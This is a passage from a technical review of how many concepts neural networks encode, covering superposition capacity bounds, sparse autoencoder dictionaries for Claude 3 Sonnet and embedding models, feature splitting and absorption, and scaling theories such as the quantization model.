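Adding a bias and a ReLU to the readout doesn't avoid the problem, since Garg and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same order for that case.

With the constants in the proof, guaranteeing success on every input takes about 550,000 dimensions for a million features, 50 of them active, and an error of ½. Random directions needed only 4,096 dimensions to get nearly everything right on typical inputs. Ivanitskiy and colleagues analysed both cases for m features in d dimensions, where each feature is either 0 or 1 and is read with a bias and a ReLU. When the active features are chosen at random, the readout almost always identifies them correctly with up to about d/log m active. Random directions can handle only about √(d/log m) active features if the readout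 must succeed on every input.

The figure for random inputs is probably more relevant to a trained network, because training minimises average loss and rare failures add little to it. But real features don't occur independently. Text about a hospital activates many related features together, and if these interfered, the same failure would recur. Training may prevent this. In the toy model, features that tended to occur together ended up almost at right angles to one another when there was enough room.

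### The effect of doubling the width

Solving Garg and colleagues' formula for the number of features gives

m ≈ e^(c × d × ε² / k²)

where c is a constant. If k and ε stay the same, doubling the width squares the number of features that fit, so a layer with room for 10,000 would have room for 100 million. But the formula contains k². If the number of active features rises by a factor of √2, from 50 to 71 for example, the wider layer has room for no more features than the narrower one.

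| Readout | Inputs it must handle | Dimensions needed | Rise in k that cancels a doubling of width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for the sparsest explanation | All | k log(m/k) | about 2 times |
| Weighted sum, bias and ReLU | Nearly all random ones | k log m | 2 times |
| Weighted sum | All | k² log m | about 1.4 times |

The number of features that fit therefore depends heavily on whether k stays the same as models grow, which the theory doesn't determine. The toy model makes the unfavourable assumption that every feature is active with the same fixed probability p, so k = pm, and doubling the number of features doubles the number active. Substituting this into k log(m/k) gives d ≈ pm log(1/p), so m grows only in proportion to d. Elhage and colleagues observed this in training, where doubling the number of dimensions only doubled the number of features learned. Sparsity still helps, as reducing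 p from 1% to 0.1% raises the number of features that fit by a factor of about 6.7.

Real models plausibly fall between these cases. A small model presumably learns common features such as "French text" first, and a larger model would mostly add rarer ones, such as the name of a little-known person. If the i-th most common feature is active with probability proportional to 1/i, then k grows only as log m. For random inputs, doubling the width would then raise m to the power of about 1.4, taking 10,000 features to about 450,000. Measurements of k in real models can't yet settle this, because they mostly come from sparse autoencoders, where the researcher's settings affect the measured k.

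### Features must be computed as well as stored

These bounds take the features as given, but in a real network, earlier layers have to compute them. Elhage and colleagues showed that a small network can compute features in superposition. They trained a network with 40 hidden units to output the absolute values of 100 features. The straightforward method uses two units per feature, so it could handle only 20. When the features were sparse enough, the network shared units among features and computed more than 20.

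Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, found a limit on this sharing. In their main example, a network receives sparse features that are either on or off and must compute m′ new ones. Each new feature is on when two particular inputs are both on, as "red square" is when "red" and "square" are. The limit comes from counting:

1. The m′ outputs can come in m′! different orders. Each order is a different task, so a network of fixed design needs different weights for each.
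2. Specifying one of m′! tasks takes about m′ log m′ bits, and the weights must hold those bits.
3. A layer that connects n units to n units has n² weights. If each holds a fixed number of bits, m′ can be at most on the order of n²/log n.

The limit still holds if the network may be wrong on some inputs, though the proof is longer. For 4,096 units, the limit is on the order of a million features, and for 16,384 units it is about 14 times higher. Doubling the width raises the limit a little less than fourfold, far less than the squaring that would be possible if the network only had to store features. Adler and Shavit conclude that the number of parameters is a good guide to how many features a network can compute.

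They also designed a network that comes close to the limit, with about √m′ log m′ units. It assigns each feature a random subset of about log m′ units. To compute "red square", the network sends "red" and "square" to the units assigned to "red square", subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU, so those units stay on only if both inputs are on. It then averages over the subset and applies a threshold to remove the interference.

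This design shows that a layer can hold many features without spreading each one across many units. By the bookkeeping identity, each unit helps encode on the order of √m′ features. Doubling the width lets the layer hold nearly four times as many features and nearly doubles the number of features per unit, but the number of units per feature hardly changes. In the code with random signs, by contrast, every feature uses every unit. Capacity alone therefore doesn't determine how many units a concept uses.

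The limit applies to a design that must be able to handle any list of outputs, and one particular list may need fewer units. Shi and colleagues describe a construction by Hänni and colleagues (2024) that makes every pairwise combination of m features readable with about √m units, when few features are active. There are about m²/2 such combinations, so Adler and Shavit's formula would require at least m units. The formula doesn't apply because "all pairs" is a single fixed task that takes almost no information to specify. Language models surely learn less regular things about the world, so the counting argument is probably a better guide for them. However, it has only been worked out for on-off features, and the resources required by the matching design grow exponentially with the number of active features.

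Estimates for networks with many layers also vary. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) contrasts a construction by Hänni and colleagues, which handles about d^(3/2) features per layer, with Adler and Shavit's nearly quadratic figure. It links the higher figure to applying a threshold after each stage. Shi and colleagues argue that the readout can't explain the whole difference, because the two constructions solve different tasks.

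### What the weights hold and what training finds

The weights also limit how many features a network could have learned. A network that had learned 6 × 10¹⁷ separate features would need to record something about each one in its weights, and no model has anywhere near that many weights. The activations have enough capacity, since recording which 50 of a million features are active takes only about 780 bits, and 4,096 activations with eight usable bits each can carry 32,768 bits. Garg and colleagues add that a next layer with n units can compute only n weighted sums, so it can't read out an exponential number of features one by one.

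A network may also learn to compute far fewer features than its weights allow, depending on the training objective. Shi and colleagues report an experiment by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), who trained 50 units to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse features. When training minimised the squared error, the network handled only 50 features. When a network of the same size was trained to minimise the fourth power of the error, which penalises large mistakes more heavily, it handled all 100, though its outputs were about a fifth too small. In that network, each feature used five to seven units, and each unit helped compute 10 to 12 features.

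Probes can overcount features, as in Olah's example of red objects, and they can do so even in an untrained network. Hänni and colleagues proved that suitable networks with random weights make all pairwise combinations of their inputs readable, so a probe for "red square" could succeed on a layer that never learned about red squares.

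## Can the concepts in a trained network be counted?

To count the features a trained network has learned, researchers have to recover them from the network's activations. Capacity limits only bound how many features the network could hold, and probes find only the concepts on a researcher's list. The main tool for recovering features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second and much simpler network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry is a direction in activation space. If entries matched the original network's features one to one, researchers could count the features by counting the entries.

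### How a sparse autoencoder works

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model that the AI company Anthropic released in March 2024. They first chose the dictionary size m. The SAE then handles each activation x in two steps:

1. The encoder gives every entry a strength, fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ). Training sets the weights eᵢ and the constant bᵢ. An entry is active if its strength is above zero.
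2. The decoder multiplies each active entry's direction dᵢ by its strength and adds up the results, plus a constant: x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ.

Training adjusts both steps to minimise the average, over many inputs, of

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which discourages having many active entries. The penalty includes the length of each direction, ‖dᵢ‖, because otherwise training could make it small by using tiny strengths and very long directions.

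The researcher also chooses λ, which affects which features the SAE finds. If an activation contains one feature with strength s, and the dictionary has an entry of length 1 in exactly that direction, the loss is (s − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = s − λ/2. The entry understates the feature's strength by λ/2, an error known as shrinkage, and it stays off if s is below λ/2. A larger λ therefore makes the SAE miss more weak features. Some SAEs replace the penalty with a top-k rule, which keeps the k strongest entries for each input and sets the rest to zero, so the researcher sets the number of active entries directly by choosing k.

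This procedure does not estimate how many features the network has. Templeton and colleagues found that the best dictionary size for a given computing budget grew with the budget over the range they tested. The size of a published dictionary therefore depends partly on how much computing power its makers had available.

### Three dictionaries for one model

Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model, using text similar to the model's training data. In all three, fewer than 300 entries were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

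| Entries | Dead entries | Live entries | Entries for "San Francisco" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1.0 million | 1 |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million | 2 |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | about 12 million | 11 |

An entry is dead if it didn't activate on any of 10 million tokens. The largest dictionary has 32 times as many entries as the smallest but only about 11 times as many live ones. Some dead entries may respond to something very rare. If an entry's trigger occurs once in 100 million tokens, a sample of 10 million has a 90% chance of missing it. But many dead entries are probably unused, since Templeton and colleagues expect better training to reduce their number.

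Many live entries seem to stand for concepts. One responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in pictures as well as text, although the SAE was trained only on text. Another responds to computer functions that add numbers. When the researchers forced this entry on while the model processed a function that multiplies 1 by 2, the model output 3, the sum. These examples were selected, but 100 randomly chosen entries also scored as more interpretable, on average, than 100 randomly chosen neurons in an automated test.

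Examining single neurons would not have revealed most of these concepts. For 82% of the entries sampled from the smallest dictionary, no neuron in any earlier layer correlated above 0.3 with the entry. This is evidence against a local code for those entries, though it doesn't show how many neurons each one involves.

Templeton and colleagues tested which concepts have an entry by giving the model a phrase such as "the physicist Richard Feynman" and taking the five entries most active on the phrase's last token. The model wrote a description of each entry, and a person judged whether any description was specific to the concept. The researchers did this for 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods.

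A concept's frequency in the training text largely determined whether it had an entry. In a dictionary with N live entries, the chance of having one passed 50% at a frequency slightly below 1/N. For the largest dictionary, this is slightly less than once in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a dictionary would need about a billion live entries to have one for a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens. The number of concepts found this way therefore depends mainly on the size of the dictionary. Frequency may also affect what the model itself learned, but the SAE was trained on text too similar to the model's to separate the two effects.

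The largest dictionary was clearly incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet can list every London borough, but only about 60% of the boroughs had a feature in the dictionary. Templeton and colleagues think the model may have orders of magnitude more features than they found, and say they have no estimate of the total. They expect that finding all of them with current methods would take much more computing power than training the model did.

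The missing boroughs are weaker evidence for missing features than they seem. Templeton and colleagues point out that a model could identify New York City by combining "large non-capital city" with "in New York state", without a separate feature for the city. A network's weights might also let it produce a fact without an activation direction dedicated to that fact. Counting the facts a model can produce is therefore an unreliable way to estimate how many features it has.

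### Entries that split and entries that disappear

The "San Francisco" entry in the smallest dictionary became eleven more specific entries in the largest, an effect called feature splitting. Some of the increase in live entries, from 1.0 million to 12 million, came from new concepts, although splitting every entry into eleven would have produced almost all of it. The two larger dictionaries, for example, had a group of entries about earthquakes with no counterpart in the smallest.

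Splitting makes it unclear when to stop counting. Olah's layer with separate colour and shape units has only eight features, but an SAE with 16 entries could give each coloured shape its own entry. The sparsity penalty may favour this, because each object then needs one active entry instead of two. Shi and colleagues describe a real case in arithmetic, where a related method learned a separate entry for each sum. At the extreme, an SAE with one entry for every training input would reconstruct the activations perfectly but reveal nothing about the network's concepts.

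Larger dictionaries can also lose broad concepts, a problem called feature absorption. Suppose a text about a dog activates two features at right angles, "animal" and "dog", each with strength 1. If each feature has its own entry, their strengths add up to 2 in the sparsity penalty. A single entry pointing along their sum reconstructs the activation equally well with a strength of √2, or about 1.41, which makes the penalty 29% lower. Training therefore favours folding "animal" into separate entries for dogs, cats and so on. The general "animal" entry then stops responding to dogs, even though the network still represents them as animals.

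In an example from Peng, Kleinberg and Garg's *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), one entry in a 512-entry dictionary responded to inputs starting with "a", including 96% of those starting with "ab". In a dictionary of 2,048 entries, the corresponding entry responded to only 24% of the "ab" inputs, and a new entry specific to "ab" responded to 87% of them. The small dictionary therefore has a detector for "starts with a", but the larger one does not.

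Peng and colleagues cite Paulo and Belrose (2025), among others, for the finding that SAEs with the same dictionary size and training data learn different features when their random starting weights differ. Each SAE may be finding a different part of a larger set of real features, in which case every count is too low. It is also possible that there may be no correct count, because the same activations can be divided up in many equally good ways.

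A low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that an SAE's entries match the network's features. Shi and colleagues report a test by Korznikov and colleagues (2026) on artificial activations made from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, using SAEs with exactly 3,200 entries. When all features were equally frequent, two common types of SAE explained about 67% of the variance, but only three of the true directions had a closely matching entry. Another type recovered nearly all of them in the same setting. On a real network, nobody could tell from the reconstruction error which outcome had occurred.

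SAEs can also miss concepts that linear probes find in the activations. Shi and colleagues describe a study of a network trained on chess moves, where the properties of the board are known. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best SAEs scored 0.48 for how well single dictionary entries identified these properties, while linear probes scored 0.98. SAEs for an untrained network scored only 0.11, so those for the trained network had found real information about the board, but far from all of it.

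### Features that vary continuously

A property such as colour or date can vary continuously, and a network may represent it as a curve or surface in activation space, called a feature manifold, rather than as the single direction assumed so far. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained SAEs on points around a circle. The circle is a single two-dimensional feature, but the loss kept falling slightly as they added dictionary entries, each covering a shorter arc, until there were dozens.

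This could stop an SAE from finding other features. Suppose the i-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to i^(−a). If every feature is either on or off, each needs exactly one entry, and an SAE with m entries has the lowest loss when they represent the m most common features. That fits the link between frequency and entries in the Claude dictionaries.

Now suppose instead that giving n entries to a feature leaves an error of n^(−β). If β is small, the error falls slowly and there is always something to gain from another entry. In the best allocation, one more entry would reduce the total loss by the same amount wherever it went:

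i^(−a) × β × nᵢ^(−β−1) = constant, so nᵢ is proportional to i^(−a/(1+β))

If a is greater than 1 + β, the most common features take up a fixed share of the dictionary's entries however large it gets. The number of features with at least one entry then grows only as m^((1+β)/a), where m is the total number of entries. For a = 1.5 and β = 0.1, ten times as many entries cover only about 5.4 times as many features. If a is less than 1 + β, the number of features covered grows in proportion to m.

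A single manifold is enough to cause the problem. Michaud and colleagues ran a simulation in which only the most common feature was a manifold and all the others were on or off. When β was small, a dictionary with 100 million entries found just 3 million features.

Nobody has measured a and β well enough to know whether this happens in real networks. When Michaud and colleagues also let the strength of the artificial features vary, so that points lay at different distances from the centre, the SAEs soon stopped adding useful entries. Real features may well vary in this way, so the severe case may be rare, but an SAE can still use several entries for one feature.

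### An effective number of features

One response to these problems is to weight entries by how much they are used. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, add up each entry's strength over a sample of inputs and divide by the total for all entries. This gives each entry a share pᵢ, and the shares add up to 1. The effective number of features is then

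F = e^H, where H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

H is the Shannon entropy, a standard measure of how evenly a total is divided. If four entries have equal shares of 0.25, H is ln 4 and F is 4. If their shares are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, H is about 0.94 and F is about 2.6, because one entry has most of the total. Dead entries have zero share, so they don't affect F. Bereska and colleagues interpret F as the number of neurons a layer would need to carry the same features without interference, and they measure superposition by dividing F by the actual number of neurons.

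F gives very little weight to rare features. Suppose 100 equally active entries account for 99% of the total strength, and 10,000 rare entries share the remaining 1%. Then F is only about 111, although 10,100 entries are in use. This makes F stable, but less useful for comparing small and large networks if the extra concepts in large networks are mostly rare.

The formula doesn't correct for splitting either. When an entry with share p splits into two equal halves, H rises by p ln 2, which multiplies F by 2^p. Splitting an entry with a 1% share this way raises F by only 0.7%, but splitting every entry doubles it. The measure can therefore stabilize only if the SAE stops splitting features as the dictionary grows.

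Bereska and colleagues tested this on networks with 64 hidden units. Each network learned three tasks that depended on whether the number of ones among four bits was odd or even. The tasks limit how many meaningful features there can be, but don't fix an exact number. The dictionaries ranged from 32 to 1,024 entries. When λ was 0.1 or more, F levelled off as the dictionary grew. When λ was 0.01, F kept rising, which Bereska and colleagues attribute to splitting. A λ of 10 suppressed the features altogether.

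The plateau is encouraging because it means that, with a suitable penalty, adding entries doesn't always produce more features, but its height isn't necessarily the true count. Bereska and colleagues say that absolute values shift with the SAE's settings and recommend using F to compare networks analysed in the same way. In their toy models, where the right answer could be calculated from the weights, the SAE-based measure had a correlation of 0.94 with that answer. This supports using the measure for comparisons, but the correlation would be just as high if every value were double the right answer.

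The researchers found better evidence for absolute counts in small transformers that reverse or sort short sequences. F was about 12 for reversing and 10 for sorting, and the networks began to fail when the researchers compressed the activations into fewer than F dimensions. So F may approximate the actual number of features in tasks this narrow, where the features are active too often to share dimensions.

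The value is much less certain for a language model. In one feed-forward layer of Pythia-70M, about 21,000 SAE entries were active at some point, and Bereska and colleagues report an effective number of 5,600. They also give a figure of about 10,000 for the same layer, roughly 20 times its number of dimensions. The answer varies almost fourfold depending on which of these three numbers is used.

In one experiment, Bereska and colleagues trained networks with dropout, which switches off units at random and so encourages a network to keep several copies of the same information. Dropout reduced F by up to half, with the greatest effect in narrow networks. They suggest that each feature took up more units, leaving room for fewer features. They didn't measure the units per feature directly, but the explanation fits the bookkeeping identity. If each unit can serve only a limited number of concepts,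 using more units per concept reduces the number of concepts.

### Do growing dictionaries find the same features?

Peng and colleagues make a stronger claim than Bereska and colleagues. They argue that a network may have a definite set of "atomic" features, and that dictionaries differ because each recovers only part of the set. Their theory assumes that every activation is exactly a sum of at most K directions from a fixed list of M, and that the directions are different enough for the active ones to be identified.

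They first prove that this list is unique if the inputs include every combination of K features in sufficiently varied strengths. No other dictionary of size M can describe all the activations with K active entries. A smaller dictionary would need at least 2K active entries on some inputs, and a dictionary of any size would need at least K on some. This answers the objection about coloured shapes if the strengths of colour and shape vary independently, but not if they always rise and fall together. A single "red square" entry has a fixed ratio of red to square, so it can't describe an activation in which red is strong and square is weak.

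The main result, the recovery principle, applies to dictionaries that are too small to hold every feature. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which feature i is active. Rank the features from most to least common, and let T(m) be the sum of pᵢ over all features beyond the m-th. If the SAE uses the right number of active entries and comes close to the lowest possible loss, it recovers every feature for which

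pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on m or M. As the dictionary grows, T(m) shrinks and more features pass the test, starting with the most common.

The proof relies on how features combine. If an SAE accurately describes all mixtures of "tree" and "river", some of its dictionary entries must span the same plane as those two features. If it also describes all mixtures of "tree" and "road", other entries must span a second plane. The two planes meet only along the "tree" direction, so the dictionary must contain an entry close to that direction. The proof works only if "tree" sometimes occurs without "river" and without "road", because no SAE could separate two features that always occur together.

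The guarantee covers few features. If feature frequencies fall with rank i as i^(−a), with a above 1, it covers on the order of m^(1−1/a) features for a dictionary of size m. For a = 2 and ignoring constants, this is 64 features for a dictionary of 4,096 and 362 for one of 131,072. If frequencies fall only as 1/i, which Templeton and colleagues mention as a possible explanation of their frequency results, the guarantee covers almost no features unless the dictionary is nearly as large as the full set of features. Peng and colleagues report that SAEs in simulations recovered many more features than the guarantee covers.

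They then tested three predictions on two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a whole text into a single vector so a computer can compare texts by meaning. The SAEs' dictionaries had between 512 and 131,072 entries and used a top-k rule, with k rising from 32 in the smallest to 128 in the largest.

If small dictionaries contain atomic features, the same features should appear in every larger dictionary. The researchers counted two entries as a match if the cosine between their directions (the dot product after scaling both to length 1) was at least 0.7. Of the entries in dictionaries of size 4,096, 73% for the Gemini model and 69% for the other model had a match in all five larger dictionaries. When the researchers instead matched entries by the inputs on which they were active, the shares were 60% and 66%.

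SAEs trained on different texts should share the features that are common in both. Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries of 16,384 entries on five collections of text, including one drawn from Wikipedia-based datasets and another that excluded them. In each pair of dictionaries, 26% to 59% of the entries matched. For principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, the share was at most 15% and usually close to zero.

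A feature that disappears through absorption should return once the dictionary is large enough. In the dictionary of 131,072 entries, a single entry again responded to 93% to 100% of inputs for each of four two-letter prefixes starting with "a", and each prefix also had its own entry. For letters, places and species, the two largest dictionaries were best at detecting both broad and narrow categories.

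These results are evidence that a larger dictionary does more than cut the same activations into finer pieces. Peng and colleagues also divided the texts into clusters, and every cluster got smaller as they increased the number of clusters. But the larger SAEs kept about as many broad entries as the small ones and added narrow ones.

The percentages make the evidence for persistence look more exact than it is. Chance can't explain the matches, because two random directions in 3,072 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. But a cosine of 0.7 is a loose standard for matching features that are supposed to be indivisible. An entry that combines "animal" and "dog" equally has a cosine of 0.71 with each, so it would count as a match for either. Principal component analysis is also a weak baseline, because its directions are nearly arbitrary when several explain similar amounts of variance.

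Whether broad features return depends on k as well as dictionary size. When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller dictionaries the same k as the largest ones, the dip in detecting "a" disappeared, so absorption may come mainly from allowing too few active entries. The arithmetic for "animal" and "dog" supports this. The combined entry incurs a smaller sparsity penalty at any dictionary size, so adding entries wouldn't bring "animal" back. Peng and colleagues therefore suspect that the penalty in the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries was too strong, and that related entries, such as those for places in San Francisco, are mixtures that include a shared feature.

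They tested only embedding models and note that internal activations, such as the residual stream, are a natural next step. They also varied the dictionary size but not the model size. Even if a network has a fixed set of atomic features, these experiments don't show how large that set is or whether it grows with the network.

### Which counts hold up

No current method gives the total number of concepts in a language model. The best-supported absolute figure is the number of dictionary entries that recur when the dictionary changes. For the two embedding models, about 2,800 to 3,000 of the 4,096 entries recur in every larger dictionary. This is a count of stable directions, and it depends heavily on the matching rule. Between the two models' largest dictionaries, Peng and colleagues found about 11,000 matching features when they required a correlation of 0.7 between activations, and 27,000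 when they required 0.5.

Decomposing the network's weights instead of its activations may eventually work better. Shi and colleagues describe work by Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) on a small language model with about 67 million parameters. The method splits the weights into simple components and marks which ones matter for each input. Training pushes the model's output to stay the same when any combination of the unimportant components is removed. When the researchers raised the number of available components from about 19,000 to 156,000, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. In SAE-like dictionaries trained for comparison, the number of live entries grew with the dictionary. But the components are steps in a computation, so their number isn't a count of concepts. A deliberate search also found combinations of supposedly unimportant components whose removal drastically changed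 the output.

Comparisons between networks are more defensible than totals, because errors that affect both networks equally cancel out. Using the same SAE settings isn't enough to make the errors equal. If one network has 100,000 features and another has a million, a dictionary of 16,384 entries could fill up on both and give the same count of live entries. The dictionary has to be large enough for that count to level off in each network.

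The limit on active entries can mislead in a similar way. If a typical input activates 30 features in one network and 100 in the other, a limit of 32 suits only the first. For the second, training the dictionary would favour entries that combine several features, and broad concepts would seem to be missing even if the network represented them clearly. A difference between two networks is therefore convincing only if it persists across a range of dictionary sizes and sparsity settings.

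## Do larger models encode more concepts?

Larger language models usually predict text better, and their loss falls along a smooth curve as size increases. Two explanations of this curve differ on whether larger models encode more concepts. One is that larger models learn more features, each rarer than the last. The other is that even small models represent nearly all the features, and larger models represent the same ones with less overlap.

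### Adding ever rarer features

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that a network's knowledge comes in indivisible pieces, which they call quanta. One quantum might retrieve a fact, another might carry out an algorithm, and a network has either learned a given quantum or it hasn't. They derive the curve as follows:

1. Number the quanta from most to least used, and suppose that quantum k helps to predict a share of tokens proportional to k^−(α+1), where α is a positive constant.
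2. Training favours the most useful quanta, so a network that has learned n quanta has learned the first n.
3. A missing quantum costs the same amount on every token where it would have helped. The avoidable loss is therefore proportional to the sum of k^−(α+1) over all k above n, which is roughly proportional to n^−α.
4. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the number of parameters N, and the avoidable loss is proportional to N^−α.

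The number of quanta should therefore grow as fast as the number of parameters. In the Pythia models, Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083, excluding the largest model they tested because it didn't fit the curve. With that exponent, a model with ten times as many parameters learns ten times as many quanta, but its loss is only 17% lower. The additional quanta make little difference because they are rare. The last one the larger model learns is about a twelfth as common as the last one the smaller model learns.

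Training data also limits how many quanta a network can learn. Michaud and colleagues assume that a network needs some minimum number of examples to learn a quantum. If the minimum were 1,000 examples, a model trained on 300 billion tokens could not learn a quantum that helps with fewer than one in 300 million tokens, however many parameters it had.

A quantum is a piece of computation, which may not correspond to a concept. Nayak and Varshney (2024), in *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus*, treat the two as similar and assume that the number of concepts is proportional to the number of parameters. Their theory's success in deriving other facts about scaling is at most indirect evidence for this assumption.

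To check that the mechanism can work, Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on 500 subtasks. Each subtask was to determine whether three particular bits out of 100 contained an odd or even number of ones. The kth most common subtask appeared with frequency proportional to k^−1.4. Wider networks learned more subtasks, roughly in order of frequency. The loss on a single subtask dropped suddenly at some width, but the average over all subtasks fell smoothly. The data had exactly the structure that the theory assumes, so the experiment doesn't show that language has that structure.

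The evidence from real text is mixed. Michaud and colleagues followed individual tokens across the Pythia models and found some that the models suddenly began to predict well at a certain size. For most tokens, however, the loss fell at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that several quanta may contribute to each of these predictions, but a gradual reduction in overlap between features would produce similar curves. They also grouped tokens automatically into apparent skills, and tentatively found that the frequencies of the groups roughly matched the exponent they had measured.

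The theory is also sensitive to how quickly the frequencies fall. A loss exponent of 0.083 means that the frequency of the kth most common quantum falls as k^−1.083. If it fell as 1/k, the predicted loss exponent would be zero, which clearly disagrees with observations, according to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025). Token frequencies do fall roughly as 1/k, though quanta needn't follow the same pattern.

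### Reducing the overlap

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) argue for the second explanation in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*. They trained versions of Elhage and colleagues' toy model with different numbers of dimensions, m, and controlled the amount of superposition through weight decay, which normally shrinks the weights. With ordinary weight decay, the network kept the most frequent features and dropped the others. When they reversed the setting so that it pushed every feature's vector towards length 1, the network represented nearly all the features.

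When the network dropped features, its loss depended on how often those features occurred, so the loss followed a power law only if the frequencies did, much as in the quantization model. When the network kept every feature, the loss came from interference between them. The squared overlap between two feature directions is typically about 1/m, where m is the network's width, and the loss was proportional to 1/m for a wide range of frequency patterns. Doubling the width therefore halved the loss, even though the network encoded no additional features.

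Even in this second case, a wider network can represent more features clearly. Liu and colleagues found that in a network of width m, about m²/2 features had directions longer than 1 and overlapped about as little as geometry allows. The rest had shorter directions and overlapped more. If the same formula held in language models, a layer of width 512 would have room for about 131,000 clearly separated features and a layer of width 4,096 for about 8.4 million. A researcher who counted only features that met some standard of clarity would then find more in the wider model, although both models represented the same features.

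Liu and colleagues compared their theory with four families of language models, including Pythia, ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in a model's vocabulary as a feature and the token's row in the model's output matrix as that feature's direction. The mean squared overlap between rows was roughly proportional to 1/m, where m is the model's width. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell as m^−0.91, close to the predicted m^−1.

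This test can't show whether the number of concepts grows. The matrix has one row per token, so the tokenizer fixes the number of features before training. A vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens would also fit in the smallest models, since m²/2 exceeds 50,000 once the width passes 316. The concepts that a small model might lack are more specific than tokens, such as a little-known person or a grammar rule in a rare language. Random directions would also give the 1/m overlap, so it isn't evidence of anything these models learned.

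The loss curve doesn't settle the dispute either. The quantization model can match any exponent with a suitable α. Liu and colleagues predict a specific value, so their agreement with the data is more impressive. But the measured exponent depends on how researchers fit the curve. Michaud and colleagues found an exponent of 0.083 for parameter count when they fitted the whole mean loss. For Chinchilla, another series of language models, Liu and colleagues cite 0.35 for only the part of the loss that depends on size. Both explanations are compatible with 0.35.

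### From partial to full representation

The two explanations may describe the same networks at different widths. *Emergent phases of superposition* examines a toy model with 10,000 equally frequent features, of which 50 are active on average. At small widths, some features have vectors of substantial length, while the rest have vectors of length near zero. As the width increases, more features gain vectors of substantial length, until all 10,000 have them.

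To count the represented features, the researchers used

r = (Σᵢ sᵢ²)² / Σᵢ sᵢ⁴

where sᵢ is the length of feature i's direction. Three directions of length 1 give r = 3, however many others have length zero. A fourth direction of length ½ raises r to only about 3.4. In the trained networks, r was larger than the number of dimensions at every width, so the networks used superposition even when they dropped some of the features.

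The transition occurs because the cost of dropping a feature doesn't depend on the width, while the cost of including it does. A dropped feature produces the same error in any network. An included feature interferes with the others, and this interference shrinks as the layer gets wider. Including every feature becomes worthwhile at a critical width of roughly

m* ≈ E ln(n/E)

where n is the number of features and E is the average number active at once. The formula leaves out a constant factor. Below the critical width, the loss falls slowly, and above it the loss is roughly proportional to 1/m, as Liu and colleagues predict.

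| Features n | Active at once E | E ln(n/E) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 50 | 265 |
| 1 million | 50 | 495 |
| 1 million | 500 | 3,800 |
| 100 million | 500 | 6,100 |

The Pythia models from 70M to 12B have widths from 512 to 5,120. If text involved a million features with 50 active at a time, even the smallest model might represent every feature. With 500 active, only the two largest would. With 100 million features, none would. The critical width is also higher when some features are rarer than others, and the network represents the rare ones last. We can't use the theory to tell whether a particular language model is above or below the transition without reliable values for the number of features (n) and the number active at a time (E).

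| Explanation | What a larger model gains | Number of features it represents |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization model | Rarer features | Grows in proportion to parameters |
| Strong superposition | Less overlap | Stays the same |
| Partial to full representation | Rarer features, then less overlap | Grows up to a critical width, then stays the same |

There is some evidence for the transition outside the toy model. *Emergent phases of superposition* describes work by Sarkar and Deka (2026), who trained narrow networks to imitate a language model. Below a critical width that followed the same formula, their loss levelled off, which the researchers attribute to discarded features. But a language model, unlike the toy model, has to compute its features. By Adler and Shavit's limit, it could be wide enough to represent every feature but have too few parameters to compute them all.

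### Widening an image classifier

The most direct early test was in *Network Dissection*, where Bau and colleagues tripled the number of filters in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, from 256 to 768, and trained the network to recognise scenes. They then counted unique detectors, the different concepts that at least one filter matched. The wider layer had many more than the standard one, although the network's accuracy was 0.5% lower. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 and 2,048 filters, didn't significantly increase the number.

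The follow-up *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* also tripled the width of the earlier convolutional layers, except the first. Accuracy rose by about 0.5% relative to standard AlexNet, and the number of unique detectors increased throughout the widened network.

Bau and colleagues suggest two reasons why the count levelled off. AlexNet may be unable to separate the concepts any further, or more concepts may not help it recognise scenes. The fixed list of concepts could also have contributed, because new concepts outside it wouldn't have been counted.

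The increase from 256 to 768 filters is also hard to interpret, because the method misses concepts spread over several filters. The wider layer may use separate filters for concepts that the narrower layer already encoded in combinations of filters, which would mean that the number of concepts stayed about the same while the encoding became more local. The nearly unchanged accuracy is consistent with this explanation.

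Some of the new detectors could be chance matches, since even the randomly rotated layer had about a fifth as many unique detectors as the original. Adding filters creates more opportunities for such matches, and the follow-up warns that the measure may favour large networks. In its comparison, ResNet has the most unique detectors and AlexNet the fewest, but VGG has the most detectors per unit.

Bau and colleagues also removed the layers that normally follow the last convolutional layer, which may explain part of the increase over standard AlexNet. This is less of a problem for the levelling off between 768 and 2,048 filters, but that result only shows that the number of detectors for the listed concepts stopped increasing in one layer of one network.

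### One dictionary for ten language models

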